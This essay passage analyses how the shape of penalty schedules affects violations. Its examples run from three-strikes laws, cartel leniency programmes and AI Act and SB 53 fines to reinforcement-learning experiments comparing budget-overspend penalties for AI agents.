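All the laws took effect between December 1993 and January 1996, when homicide was falling fast across the country. Anything else that slowed the fall in these 24 states would look like an effect of the laws, and their homicide trend was already worse than that of other states. Between 1990 and 1993, the homicide rate rose by 4.4% in the states that were about to pass a law and fell by 2% in the others. In a year-by-year test, homicide grew about 4 or 5 percentage points faster in the three-strikes states in each of the three years before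 the law, although none of those differences was clearly more than chance. It then grew about 9 or 10 points faster in the year of the law and the year after. Marvell and Moody emphasize this jump, which does support their case, but the laws cannot explain the gap that was already opening before they passed.

The estimated effect also depends on the choice of comparison states. Homicides in New York, which passed no such law, fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998. Leaving New York out reduces the estimate to 7–8%.

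The pattern across states is harder to reconcile with the claim that flat penalties led to killings. California should have had the clearest increase, because it used its law far more than other states did. By July 1998, its courts had sentenced 4,468 people under the law, or 142 per million residents. Florida and Georgia had sentenced 8 per million, and most other states had hardly used their laws. Yet the estimate for California is a 3% rise or a 3% fall in homicides, depending on the method, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Georgia, whose law was the second harshest, has one of the next smallest estimates. The largest is for North Dakota, which had between 1 and 14 homicides a year.

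Marvell and Moody suggest that where courts used the law heavily, it also prevented some murders by deterring criminals or locking them up, and that elsewhere criminals feared a law that would probably never have applied to them. Both explanations are possible, but together they make the theory compatible with almost any pattern. It seems more likely that much of the gap had nothing to do with penalties. *Impacts of 'Three Strikes and You're Out' on Crime Trends in California* (Chen 2008), which uses data up to 2005, also finds that murder rates fell more slowly in states with these laws. But it too compares states, so the same doubt applies.

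Iyengar, working from individual records, found no increase in murder. If anything, it became slightly less common among reoffenders with strikes. She notes that premeditated murder could still bring the death penalty, so the schedule still had a harsher penalty for it. Her result is weak evidence against an increase, though, because only about 1% of the new crimes in her data were murders. A 10% increase would have raised that share by a tenth of a percentage point, which is smaller than her margin of error.

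### Do offenders notice the schedule?

In *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's law by comparing two groups. As Roodman describes the study, people in the first group had been convicted of two strikes, while people in the second had also faced two strikeable charges but were convicted of a lesser offence on one of them. Prosecutors and judges have discretion over which charges lead to convictions, so people who face similar charges can end up with different records. If luck largely decided who ended up in which group, the groups differed mainly in the sentence they would face next time.

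After release, the police arrested the people with two strikes about 15% less often. This is a weak response to such a large increase in the threatened sentence. Roodman calculates that arrests fell 1.2% for each 10% increase in the sentence.

Roodman obtained the data and found reasons to doubt even that. People with two strikes had an average of 7.6 earlier arrests, compared with 8.5 for the others, so they may simply have been less active criminals. Nearly all of the difference after release was in drug arrests, with almost none in the violent and property crimes that the FBI uses to calculate the national crime rate. It would be odd if the threat of life in prison stopped people from selling drugs but not from stealing, and Roodman concludes that the two groups probably differed from the start. Iyengar separately objects that the law itself may have changed who got convicted. The share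 of cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10% after 1994. A flat schedule also gives defendants little reason to plead guilty, since they face 25 years either way.

Penalties also jump when a young person becomes an adult under criminal law, which happens at 18 in Florida. David Lee and Justin McCrary studied people there who had been arrested at least once by the age of 17, and found no sudden drop in arrests at their 18th birthday.

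The response to a mass release of prisoners in Italy was much stronger. In August 2006 the government freed some 22,000 people, but anyone who committed another serious crime within five years would also have to serve the rest of the old sentence. The time left to serve depended on when each person had entered prison. Over the next seven months, each additional month left reduced the chance of returning to prison by 0.16 percentage points. People with more time left had also spent less time in overcrowded prisons, which might explain some of the difference, although Roodman thinks deterrence is the likelier cause. The released prisoners had just learned exactly how many months they each risked, much like a driver who has seen a speed camera. A thief in California would instead have to know how the state sentences robbery and theft at the second and third strike, although Iyengar cites evidence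 that criminals do know what sentence they are eligible for.

### When penalties become steeper

Three-strikes laws flattened the schedule, but other American laws made it steeper by adding years to a sentence if the offender used a gun. This gives a robber a reason to leave the gun at home. David Abrams studied about 500 of the largest police jurisdictions from 1965 to 2002 and found that gun robberies fell after states passed these laws, but found no clear change in gun assaults. Roodman repeated the analysis with monthly figures and a statistical method for filling gaps in the records, which raised the share of the US population covered from about 40% to 80%. The fall in gun robberies then no longer stood out from a decline already under way.

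*Marginal Deterrence at Work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2017) compares states with flatter and steeper penalty schedules instead of studying a change in the law. It uses a 2004 survey of US prison inmates and ranks each person's crime on the 43-level scale of the federal sentencing guidelines, where marijuana trafficking is at level 13, unarmed robbery at 21 and first-degree murder at 43. The main sample has about 8,000 people, with arrests between 1953 and 2003. The average year of arrest is 1999, so the sample contains far more evidence about the 1990s than about the 1950s.

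Sentences rise by an average of 2.1% per level, which makes a sentence for unarmed robbery about 18% longer than one for trafficking marijuana. They rise with level in 38 of the 40 states with enough inmates to estimate the trend. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if judges cared only about giving people what they deserved.

Most of the study therefore tests more specific predictions from the model by Mookherjee and Png, in which a state chooses its penalties to preserve marginal deterrence. The model predicts that a state will punish all crimes more severely if its maximum penalty is higher, and less severely if policing is expensive. Crinò and colleagues find that sentences are 20–30% longer in states with a death penalty, even though the sample excludes people sentenced to death or to life in prison. The difference is close to zero for minor crimes and grows with the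 severity of the crime. A 10% increase in police wages goes with sentences that are 3–6% shorter. These results concern the behaviour of legislators and courts, and don't show whether criminals notice the penalties.

The evidence on criminals is a much smaller part of the study. Crinò and colleagues split the 40 states in half by the steepness of their schedules. In the steeper half, a slope one standard deviation steeper (a typical difference between states) is associated with average crime severity about 8.6% lower and relatively fewer inmates at the upper severity levels. Neither relationship appears in the flatter half.

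The correlation is based on only 20 states in each half, and it could arise in other ways. States where grave crimes are rare may find it easier to afford long sentences for them. Excluding life sentences could also matter, because a state that punishes the worst crimes harshly may give more of its worst offenders life, which would remove them from the sample and make the remaining crimes look milder. The relationship is also missing in the flatter half, which is strange because criminals there have the least to lose by committing a graver crime, and a slightly steeper schedule ought to help.

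Crinò and colleagues acknowledge that their sentencing results show cause and effect only if the maximum penalty and the cost of policing are independent of other influences on sentences. They address this in several ways, including comparing each state with itself over time. The comparison of crime severity has no such checks. It makes marginal deterrence somewhat more plausible, but it can't support their further suggestion that the death penalty prevents crimes not punishable by death.

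### Drug weights and prosecutors

In all these studies, the authorities record what the offender did and the schedule determines the sentence. Prosecutors can also start with the sentence they want and record an offence that carries it. In US federal law, dealing in more than a set weight of crack cocaine carries a minimum sentence of ten years. In 2010 Congress raised that weight from 50 grams to 280.

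Cody Tuttle, in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (2019), found that the share of cases with a recorded weight of 280 grams or slightly more rose sharply after 2010. Dealers who knew the rule would carry just under 280 grams, so their choices should produce a spike below the threshold, like the spikes in Pakistani tax returns. Prosecutors have some control over the recorded weight because it can include drugs that the police never seized, such as those a witness remembers from earlier deals.

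Tuttle found the excess of cases at 280 grams in prosecutors' case files but not in data on drug seizures. About 20–30% of prosecutors accounted for it. The increase was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants, and differences in criminal history or the amount seized did not explain this gap. The share of cases at 280 grams fell after 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that a jury must find any fact that triggers a minimum sentence. The ruling made a doubtful weight harder to prove.

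This is stronger evidence than most of the three-strikes research, because the spike appeared at a number that had no special meaning before 2010 and shrank when inflating the weight became harder. Inflated weights also affect the threshold's ability to deter. A dealer caught with 200 grams may end up with 280 on the record, so staying below the threshold offers less protection than the written law implies.

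Prosecutors also shaped California's three-strikes schedule. Iyengar cites an official analysis that found Kern County more than 13 times as likely as San Francisco to send an arrested person to state prison with a longer sentence under the law. Marvell and Moody add that prosecutors could obtain guilty pleas with heavier sentences just by threatening a third strike. The schedule an offender faced therefore depended on the county and the prosecutor, and the number of people sentenced under the law understates its reach.

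### Drivers who leave a crash

Drink-driving laws can create an incentive to flee. A drunk driver who hits someone can stay and take a breath test, or leave and risk the penalty for leaving. If the penalty for injuring someone while drunk is heavier, the driver may be better off leaving, even if they expect the police to visit the next day, because the alcohol will be out of their system by then. The injured person may go without help.

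There is little evidence on whether drivers respond to this difference in penalties. The police often can't tell whether a driver who fled had been drinking, so the most relevant cases are missing from the records. A tougher law may also reduce the number of drunk drivers on the road, which could change the share of drivers who flee even if no driver became more or less willing to flee. A convincing study would need a change in one penalty but not the other, and a way to separate its effect on crashes from its effect on what drivers do afterwards.

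Research on drink-driving laws shows that their effect depends heavily on the chance of being tested. In 1967 Britain made it a crime to drive with more than 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights dropped noticeably, then began to rise again. H. Laurence Ross, whose work Roodman summarizes, suggested that publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of being caught, and that they gradually learned it was lower. In 1970 the police gave one breath test for every two million miles driven. A driver who waits for the police after a serious crash is far more likely to be tested than one on an ordinary journey, so a heavier drink-driving penalty could affect the decision to stay at the scene more than the decision to drive.

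## Corporate fines, penalty caps and leniency for self-reporting

A company that discovers a violation in its own business can report it or hope that nobody finds out, much like the drunk driver after a crash. Unlike the driver, it can often get a lower penalty by coming forward. Corporate compliance laws build their penalty schedules from a few standard parts: a fixed maximum per violation, a maximum set as a percentage of turnover (annual revenue), a multiple of what the company gained, and reductions for disclosure.

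A fine set as a multiple of the gain rises with the gain. US federal courts can fine a company up to twice its gain or twice its victims' loss. A fine of twice the gain is enough to deter violations only if the authorities catch more than half of them. The court also has to work out the gain, which in a price-fixing case means estimating what prices would have been without the cartel. The American Antitrust Institute (2014), which has asked the US Sentencing Commission to double cartel fines, cites an estimate that price-fixers gain 10% of the selling price on average, or $100 million on sales of $1 billion. If the authorities caught 15% of cartels, the fine would have to be about $667 million to offset that gain on average.

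### Two companies under the same cap

Maximum fines are easier to apply, but companies of different sizes reach them at very different points. Suppose a company can save 0.5% of its annual turnover each month by skipping a required safety procedure. The regulator catches half of all violations and sets the fine at three times the saving, up to a maximum. Without the maximum, the expected fine would be 1.5 times the saving, and no company would gain by skipping the procedure.

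| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | €20 million | €20 billion |
| Saving per month | €100,000 | €100 million |
| Fine reaches a fixed maximum of €1 million after | 3.3 months | 2.4 hours |
| Violation becomes profitable under that maximum after | 5 months | 3.6 hours |
| Maximum of 3% of turnover | €600,000 | €600 million |
| Fine reaches that maximum after | 2 months | 2 months |
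| Violation becomes profitable under that maximum after | 3 months | 3 months |

The fixed maximum hardly matters to the large company, while the percentage treats both companies alike. The percentage is more lenient than the fixed maximum for the small company, which is one reason to combine it with a fixed amount.

But a turnover-based maximum doesn't increase as the violation grows. After two months, both companies can keep skipping the procedure without adding to the fine. The maximum is high enough for a large company to notice, but it encourages gambles as any other cap does.

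Turnover is also only a rough guide to what a company stands to gain. A supermarket chain has enormous sales but thin profits, while a technology start-up may have almost no sales and still gain a great deal by releasing a product before its competitors.

### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million figure is the higher one for providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €15 million, or nine months' revenue, while one with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum of €600 million.

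This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments passed in July postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. The same amendments banned two more practices outright, with effect from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

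Article 99 in *Chapter XII* of the Act sets a higher maximum for banned practices, €35 million or 7% of turnover. INNOQ's summary, *Article 99*, lists two lower maximums, €15 million or 3% for breaking other obligations and €7.5 million or 1% for giving the authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts instead of the higher.

The low maximum fine for false information is a problem. Sanchirico argued that penalties can discourage a cover-up only if they are heavier than the penalty for what it covers up, and here they are lighter. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion is using a banned practice and expects the maximum fine of €1.4 billion if the authorities find out. A lie that lowers the chance of this by 20 percentage points saves it €280 million on average. The maximum fine for the lie is €200 million, so the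 company would come out ahead on average even if the authorities were certain to discover the lie.

The Act gives companies some reason to come forward, because Article 99 requires national authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company reported the infringement itself. But the Act promises no particular reduction, so a company can't weigh the discount against the risks of hiding.

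All of these amounts are ceilings. Below them, the authorities decide how much a longer or graver violation adds to the fine, and there is not yet enough enforcement practice to show how they will do so. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a provider more than 3% of its turnover, so a provider that already expects the maximum fine still has something to lose.

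### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). They can be penalized for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a prohibited statement, or not following their own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

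Under this law, a large developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million. The maximum penalty is therefore less than 0.2% of revenue for every company that can incur it, and 0.005% for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that SB 1047, a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would be $20 million and then $60 million. An advantage of computing cost over turnover is that it is high even for a start-up that trains a huge model before it has any customers.

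Under SB 53, the penalty for a single violation rises with severity up to $1 million, and each further violation can add up to another $1 million. The maximum total penalty therefore depends on how courts count violations. If a developer repeats a false statement in ten documents, the maximum could be $1 million or $10 million.

The penalty alone also gives a developer little incentive to report an incident. If disclosure would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a penalty of at most $1 million, imposed only if the state finds out, isn't enough to make it disclose. Developers have other reasons to report, such as the law's protection for whistleblowers, which makes incidents harder to hide. A developer can also avoid penalties for breaking its own framework by writing one that promises less. Both laws are too new for anyone to have measured whether developers respond in these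 ways.

### Counting cartels that nobody has found

Discounts for self-reporting have a longer record, and the best-studied are for cartels. In the United States, the first member to report a cartel and cooperate fully can avoid all government penalties. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program*, note that applications rose to roughly two a month after the Department of Justice revised this leniency programme in 1993. More than 50 jurisdictions now have similar programmes.

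Authorities see only the cartels they catch, so a large number of leniency applications doesn't prove that there are fewer cartels. A rise in cases may mean that more companies are fixing prices or that fewer are getting away with it, and a fall is just as ambiguous.

The timing of the change can help solve this problem. Suppose that each year 20 cartels form and the authority catches 10% of existing cartels, and that cartels end only when caught. The number of cartels then settles at 200, with 20 cases a year. The table shows how many cases the authority would have after different changes.

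| Change | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority catches 20% | 40 | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| It catches 20%, and only 10 cartels form each year | 40 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| It still catches 10%, but 30 cartels form each year | 20 | 23 | 26 | 30 |

Better detection makes the number of cases jump at once, because the authority catches cartels that already existed, whereas more offending raises the number slowly. If cases jump and later fall below their old level, the most likely explanation is that detection improved and fewer cartels formed.

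Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, derived predictions of this kind from a model of cartel behaviour and tested them on every US cartel indictment and information (a formal charge filed without a grand jury) over 20 years. The results were consistent with the leniency programme improving both detection and deterrence.

The later fall in cases is the weak point, because cartels might have become rarer or the survivors might have learned to hide better, and the court records would look the same either way. Any other change in cartel enforcement around 1993 could also have contributed. Steffen Brenner started from the same problem when he studied the European programme, and he found no significant increase in deterrence after 1996.

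### Cartels in a laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome act as companies. They played in pairs, setting prices from 0 to 12 over at least 20 periods, and the computer occasionally gave everyone a new partner. If both players charged the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both charged 9, each earned 180. But if one charged 9 and the other undercut them by charging 7, the player charging 7 earned 296 and the partner earned 20.

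Before setting prices, the two players could agree to discuss them, which counted as forming a cartel. In three of the four main versions of the game, an undetected cartel had a 10% chance of discovery in each period, and discovery meant a fine of 200 for each member. Players could also report their own cartel, either secretly before seeing the other's price or after seeing it. With fines alone, a player who reported still paid the full fine. With leniency, a sole reporter paid nothing, and with a reward, the sole reporter also received the partner's fine.

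| | No enforcement | Fines alone | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Players who reported secretly when they undercut | – | 0.2% | 70% | 91% |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price when a pair first formed a cartel | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

Leniency more than halved the number of cartels compared with fines alone. This is much more direct evidence of deterrence than court records can provide. But average prices were about the same as with no enforcement, because the cartels that still formed charged more.

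One possible explanation is that enforcement discouraged players from joining a cartel only to cheat on it. With no enforcement, 27% of players charged 4 or less when they first formed a cartel, compared with about 16% under fines alone and 17% under leniency. Bigoni and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because players who charged 5 or more also chose higher prices under fines.

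With fines alone, players seem to have used the fine to discourage one another from undercutting. In 29% of the cases where only the partner had undercut, the other player reported the cartel after seeing the prices, accepting a 200-point fine so that the partner would be fined 200 points too. When Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report in some of the Rome sessions, the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6.

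Under leniency, cheats usually reported first, so nobody could punish them this way. Their punishment came later, because a pair almost never formed another cartel after one had betrayed the other, and prices stayed low. Players who had seen this may have been more reluctant to cheat. With a reward for reporting, the temptation was too strong, and players reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first period.

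The players were not executives, and the game was much simpler than a real market. It also had a threshold penalty, since agreeing on a price of 9 carried the same fine as agreeing on 4. Bigoni and colleagues suggest testing fines that increase with a cartel's accumulated profits, which might change the result for prices.

### Does leniency make offending cheaper?

The obvious objection to leniency is that it lowers the expected penalty. FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders* reports that 52% of convicted cartel members in the EU receive leniency, with an average reduction of 45%. If these members would otherwise have paid typical fines, leniency lowers the average fine by about 23%. The chance of conviction would have to rise by about 31% to keep the expected fine unchanged. A company that expects the discount may also be more willing to join a cartel.

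However, a cartel member doesn't know who will get the discount. In the experiment, two players who kept to a price of 9 earned 160 each per period, after subtracting an expected fine of 20. With fines alone, a player who undercut could expect 276 in that period and left the partner with an expected zero. With leniency, a player who undercut and secretly reported earned 296, only 20 more, but the partner ended up with −180. A firm that fears its partner will report first therefore has reason not to join a cartel.

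I find the reply convincing for a discount that only the first reporter can get.

 It is weaker where later reporters get something too, as they do in the EU, because losing the race then costs less.

Harrington and Chang point out that leniency cases also take up the authority's time. In their model, the chance that a cartel pays penalties without anyone confessing is the chance that the authority hears of it, multiplied by the share of such cases it investigates and the share of those it wins. For example, if an authority hears of 20% of cartels, investigates all of them and wins 75% of the cases, the chance is 15%. If leniency applications keep its staff so busy that it investigates only half of the other cases and wins 60% of those, the chance falls to 6%. A cartel whose members trust one another is then safer than it was before the leniency programme, and its members have less reason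 to confess. Harrington and Chang find that the number of cartels can rise under plausible conditions, even when there are many leniency applications.

This doesn't have to happen. A case with a confessing insider may take much less work, and if the programme deters enough cartels, there will be fewer other cases to investigate. An authority that chose its cases purely to minimize the number of cartels could not do worse with a leniency programme than without one, since it could always turn applicants away. Harrington and Chang assume that the authority accepts every application, which is close to how a senior European Commission official described the Commission's practice.

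### Companies with no partner to fear

A company that breaks environmental rules on its own has no accomplice who might report first, and neither does a model that developers train to confess its errors. The discount for self-reporting therefore has to outweigh, by itself, the chance of never being caught. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Sanchirico noted that most of the violations they disclose are minor.

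Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their regulatory compliance and their environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter enforcement these companies received was warranted.

The lighter enforcement makes compliance records hard to interpret, because a regulator that inspects a factory less often will find fewer violations there even if nothing has changed. A measure that doesn't depend on inspectors is therefore useful. In the 2008 working-paper version, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution declined on average at facilities that had committed to self-policing. Such releases can happen whether or not an inspector visits, although a facility may still have some control over whether they are recorded.

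Disclosure may not have caused the improvement. A company whose managers have just decided to take pollution seriously is likely to disclose old violations and also to have fewer new ones. This matters less to a regulator deciding whom to inspect, because disclosure can be a useful sign of good behaviour without causing it. But the working paper found strong evidence of improvement only at facilities with clean compliance records, and none at those with worse records. A regulator that relaxed inspections for everyone who disclosed would risk relaxing them at the facilities that most needed inspecting.

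## Training experiments in which every violation is measured

Studies of companies and offenders have to allow for violations that nobody detected. Some AI training experiments avoid this by studying a violation that a program can count. The model gets a budget, such as 2,000 tokens or 15 steps, and exceeding it is a violation. The program counts every token or step, so the probability of detection is 1, and differences in results between penalty schedules can't come from hidden violations.

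In the broadest comparison of this kind, Lamb and colleagues further trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, under eleven scoring rules. Within each setting, they kept the prompts, budgets and training algorithm the same. Most tasks came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps. These tasks had a budget of steps, tokens or calls to the apps. The other tasks came from BabyAI, a text-based gridworld, and had a budget of turns. The agents could see their remaining budget at every turn.

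### The eleven scoring rules

In the table, R is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it fails, and c is its spending divided by the budget, so c = 1.5 means 50% over budget. Λ is a penalty that the training program adjusts during training. The S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the score for solving the task at 10% and 100% over budget.

| Rule | Score | Shape of the penalty | 10% over | 100% over |
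|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Std | R | None | 1 | 1 |
| Trunc | R, but the attempt stops at the budget | Cut-off | – | – |
| Gate | R within budget, 0 beyond it | Threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R within budget, −1 beyond it | Threshold | −1 | −1 |
| Rate | R within budget, R − Λ beyond it | Threshold with an adjustable height of up to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5(c − 1) beyond budget | Linear from the budget, capped at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
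| Linear-Cost | R − c/2 | Linear from the first action, capped at 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Exp-Mag | R·e^(−2(c − 1)) beyond budget | Steep at first, then flattening | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2(c − 1)) beyond budget | Steep at first, then flattening | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | S-shaped, steepest at the budget | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Dual | R − Λ − 0.5(c − 1) beyond budget | Threshold of up to 0.5 plus Linear-Mag | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.5 |

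Several of these rules come from the training of large models. Lamb and colleagues took Gate-Neg from Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Linear-Mag adapts the length penalty in *DAPO* (2025), a method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University developed to train models on long mathematical reasoning. The original penalty is zero for responses of up to 16,384 tokens, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 20,480 tokens. Before the penalty, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens ends up with 0.5.

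A flat penalty for overlong responses can punish sound reasoning just because it ran out of space, so *DAPO* raises the penalty gradually. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 38% to 41% when the researchers added this gradual penalty and one other improvement to a system that already ignored responses cut off by the length limit. Capping the penalty does little harm here, because the model has to stop at 20,480 tokens anyway. In Linear-Mag, the penalty stops rising at twice the budget, but an agent with a small budget can spend far more than that.

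None of the eleven rules is convex beyond the budget, and every penalty either has a cap or flattens out. The experiment therefore can't show whether a convex penalty would work better. The penalties differ in height as well as shape, so some of the comparisons are hard to interpret.

### Success and compliance

Before this training, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget and the smaller one only 19%, even though the prompt stated the budget. Training on task success alone helped, but the better penalties did more to raise both success within budget and compliance, the share of attempts that end within budget whether or not they succeed.

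The next table shows success within budget for the ten rules that depend on the budget, averaged over eight settings: three AppWorld resources and BabyAI, each with two model sizes. The gap is the average distance, in percentage points, from the most successful rule at each budget.

| Rule | Highest success (% of budgets) | Within 2 points of the highest (% of budgets) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
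| Dual | 10.8 | 38.8 | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4 | 39.8 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6 | 39.3 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1 | 36.9 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0 | 39.2 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8 | 22.9 | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1 | 26.0 | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1 | 26.0 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6 | 20.5 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | 3.1 | 6.5 | 14.01 |

Sigmoid-Gate most often had the highest success at a given budget, while Dual was closest to the best on average. But most of the comparisons rest on one training run per rule and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the rules in one setting, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few points. The top six rules' average gaps from the best differ by only 1.4 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. The poor result for Linear-Mag is more reliable, because Sigmoid-Gate generally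 stayed ahead of it at tight and intermediate budgets in the repeated runs.

Linear-Mag probably did badly because its penalty is low near the budget. Solving a task at 10% over budget scores 0.95, and even an enormous overspend leaves a score of 0.5, while failing within budget scores 0. An agent therefore has little reason to stop before it goes over. Linear-Cost's penalty rises at the same rate between the budget and twice the budget, yet its average gap was only 3.75. It also rewards spending less than the budget, which gives an agent a reason to leave a margin. The margin helps because spending varies between attempts, so an agent that aims exactly at the budget will often exceed it.

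Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance, including on harder AppWorld tasks and on ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark that the agents had not trained on. It also reduced task success somewhat. Suppose an agent near its limit has a 40% chance of solving the task in time if it continues, and will otherwise overspend. Continuing is worth 0.4 under Gate but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under Gate-Neg. Giving up is worth 0 under both, so only the Gate-Neg agent should give up. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that the heavier penalty makes agents hesitant near the limit.

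Trunc and Gate both give credit only for success within budget, but Trunc's average gap was more than twice Gate's. Under Trunc, the attempt ends at the limit, so training never includes what the agent would have done next. Under Gate, the agent continues past the limit, and if another attempt at the same task succeeds within budget, training makes all the actions in the over-budget attempt less likely.

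*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) suggests that the shape of a penalty makes only a modest difference once the rest of the training works well. The researchers improved the algorithm for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tried four length penalties with it. One was a plain cut-off, which gives zero reward to any response over the limit. The choice of penalty changed the balance between accuracy and length, but no penalty consistently gave both higher accuracy and shorter answers. The cut-off was competitive with the more complicated penalties and took less computing because the model didn't have to finish its overlong responses.

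### Do flat penalties lead to all-in overspending?

Under Gate and Gate-Neg, an agent that goes one step over budget gets the same score as one that goes thirty steps over. Lamb and colleagues found that, among attempts that went over budget, the average overspend was comparatively small under both rules. This is the opposite of the all-in prediction, which is that agents rarely overspend but go far beyond the budget when they do. The researchers conclude that a penalty doesn't need to grow with the overspend to keep overspends small.

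The average overspend counts only the attempts that go over budget, so it tends to make compliant agents look bad. Suppose an agent goes 10% over budget in 40 of 100 attempts and 100% over in another 10. Its average overspend is 28%. If training eliminates the 40 small overspends and changes nothing else, the average rises to 100%, although the agent now behaves better. This makes Gate-Neg's result more impressive, because it produced the highest compliance and its remaining overspends were still small.

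The result doesn't refute the all-in prediction, though, because an all-in gamble requires the benefit to keep rising after the penalty has stopped. In the worked example with the capped fine, the agent went to 6 because it kept the gain from each extra unit of violation. An agent that has overspent under Gate or Gate-Neg gets nothing for solving the task, so it has no reason to keep going.

Under Rate, the penalty is flat, and an agent that has crossed the limit still scores one point more for solving the task than for failing, however much it spends. The same is true of Linear-Mag beyond twice the budget. The finding about small overspends concerns Gate and Gate-Neg, so it doesn't show that a flat penalty is safe when the agent keeps the reward for success.

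The training algorithm may also discourage large overspends under a flat penalty. Lamb and colleagues apply an attempt's relative score to each of its tokens without dividing by the attempt's length. Under a token budget, an attempt that is 200% over has twice as many tokens as one that is 50% over, so the same negative score produces more total downward pressure. The original version of GRPO divides by length, which removes this difference.

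Time limits also capped some of the overspends. The larger model could take at most 40 steps in AppWorld, so it could exceed a budget of 29 by at most 38%, but a budget of 10 by up to 300%. This cap explains some of the difference in overspending between tight and generous budgets.

### When a threshold gives no signal

A threshold with a flat penalty can fail in training even when it would deter a person who understood it, because the penalty cancels out when every attempt in a group incurs it. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, overspending by 10%, 50%, 100% and 200%. Under Gate-Neg, each scores −1, so their relative scores are all zero.

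The table compares this with Linear-Mag, the same linear penalty without a cap, and a convex penalty of 0.5 times the square of the overspend. A positive number means training makes the attempt more likely.

| Overspend | Threshold | Linear, capped | Linear, no cap | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +0.28 | +0.40 | +0.65 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.18 | −0.05 | +0.16 |
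| 200% | 0 | −0.18 | −0.55 | −1.34 |

The linear penalty ranks all four attempts, but with the cap it no longer distinguishes 100% from 200%. The convex penalty also ranks all four, but its penalty for the worst attempt lowers the average so much that an attempt at twice the budget gets a positive score. Training would make that attempt more probable until extreme overspends became rare. A convex penalty may therefore guide training poorly among moderate violations when a group also contains a very large one.

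If a fifth attempt is added that fails within budget, Gate-Neg scores it 0 and the others −1. It is then 0.8 above the average, so training favours it. Gate scores all five 0, so the group still gives no signal. Gate can teach an agent to stay within budget only when at least one attempt succeeds within budget, which may be another reason Gate-Neg produced better compliance.

Groups of attempts that provide no training signal are common. Liu, Dong and colleagues had their model attempt each question 16 times and gave zero to every response longer than 4,000 tokens. Early in training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because every response was too long.

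The questions that give no signal are mainly the hard ones. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 75% of responses to AIME questions went over a limit of 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on an easier set, MATH500. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token limit lowered its accuracy from 28.9% to 19.2% on AIME and from 83.9% to 77.7% on MATH500. The model rarely got any credit for its attempts to solve the hard questions within a few thousand tokens.

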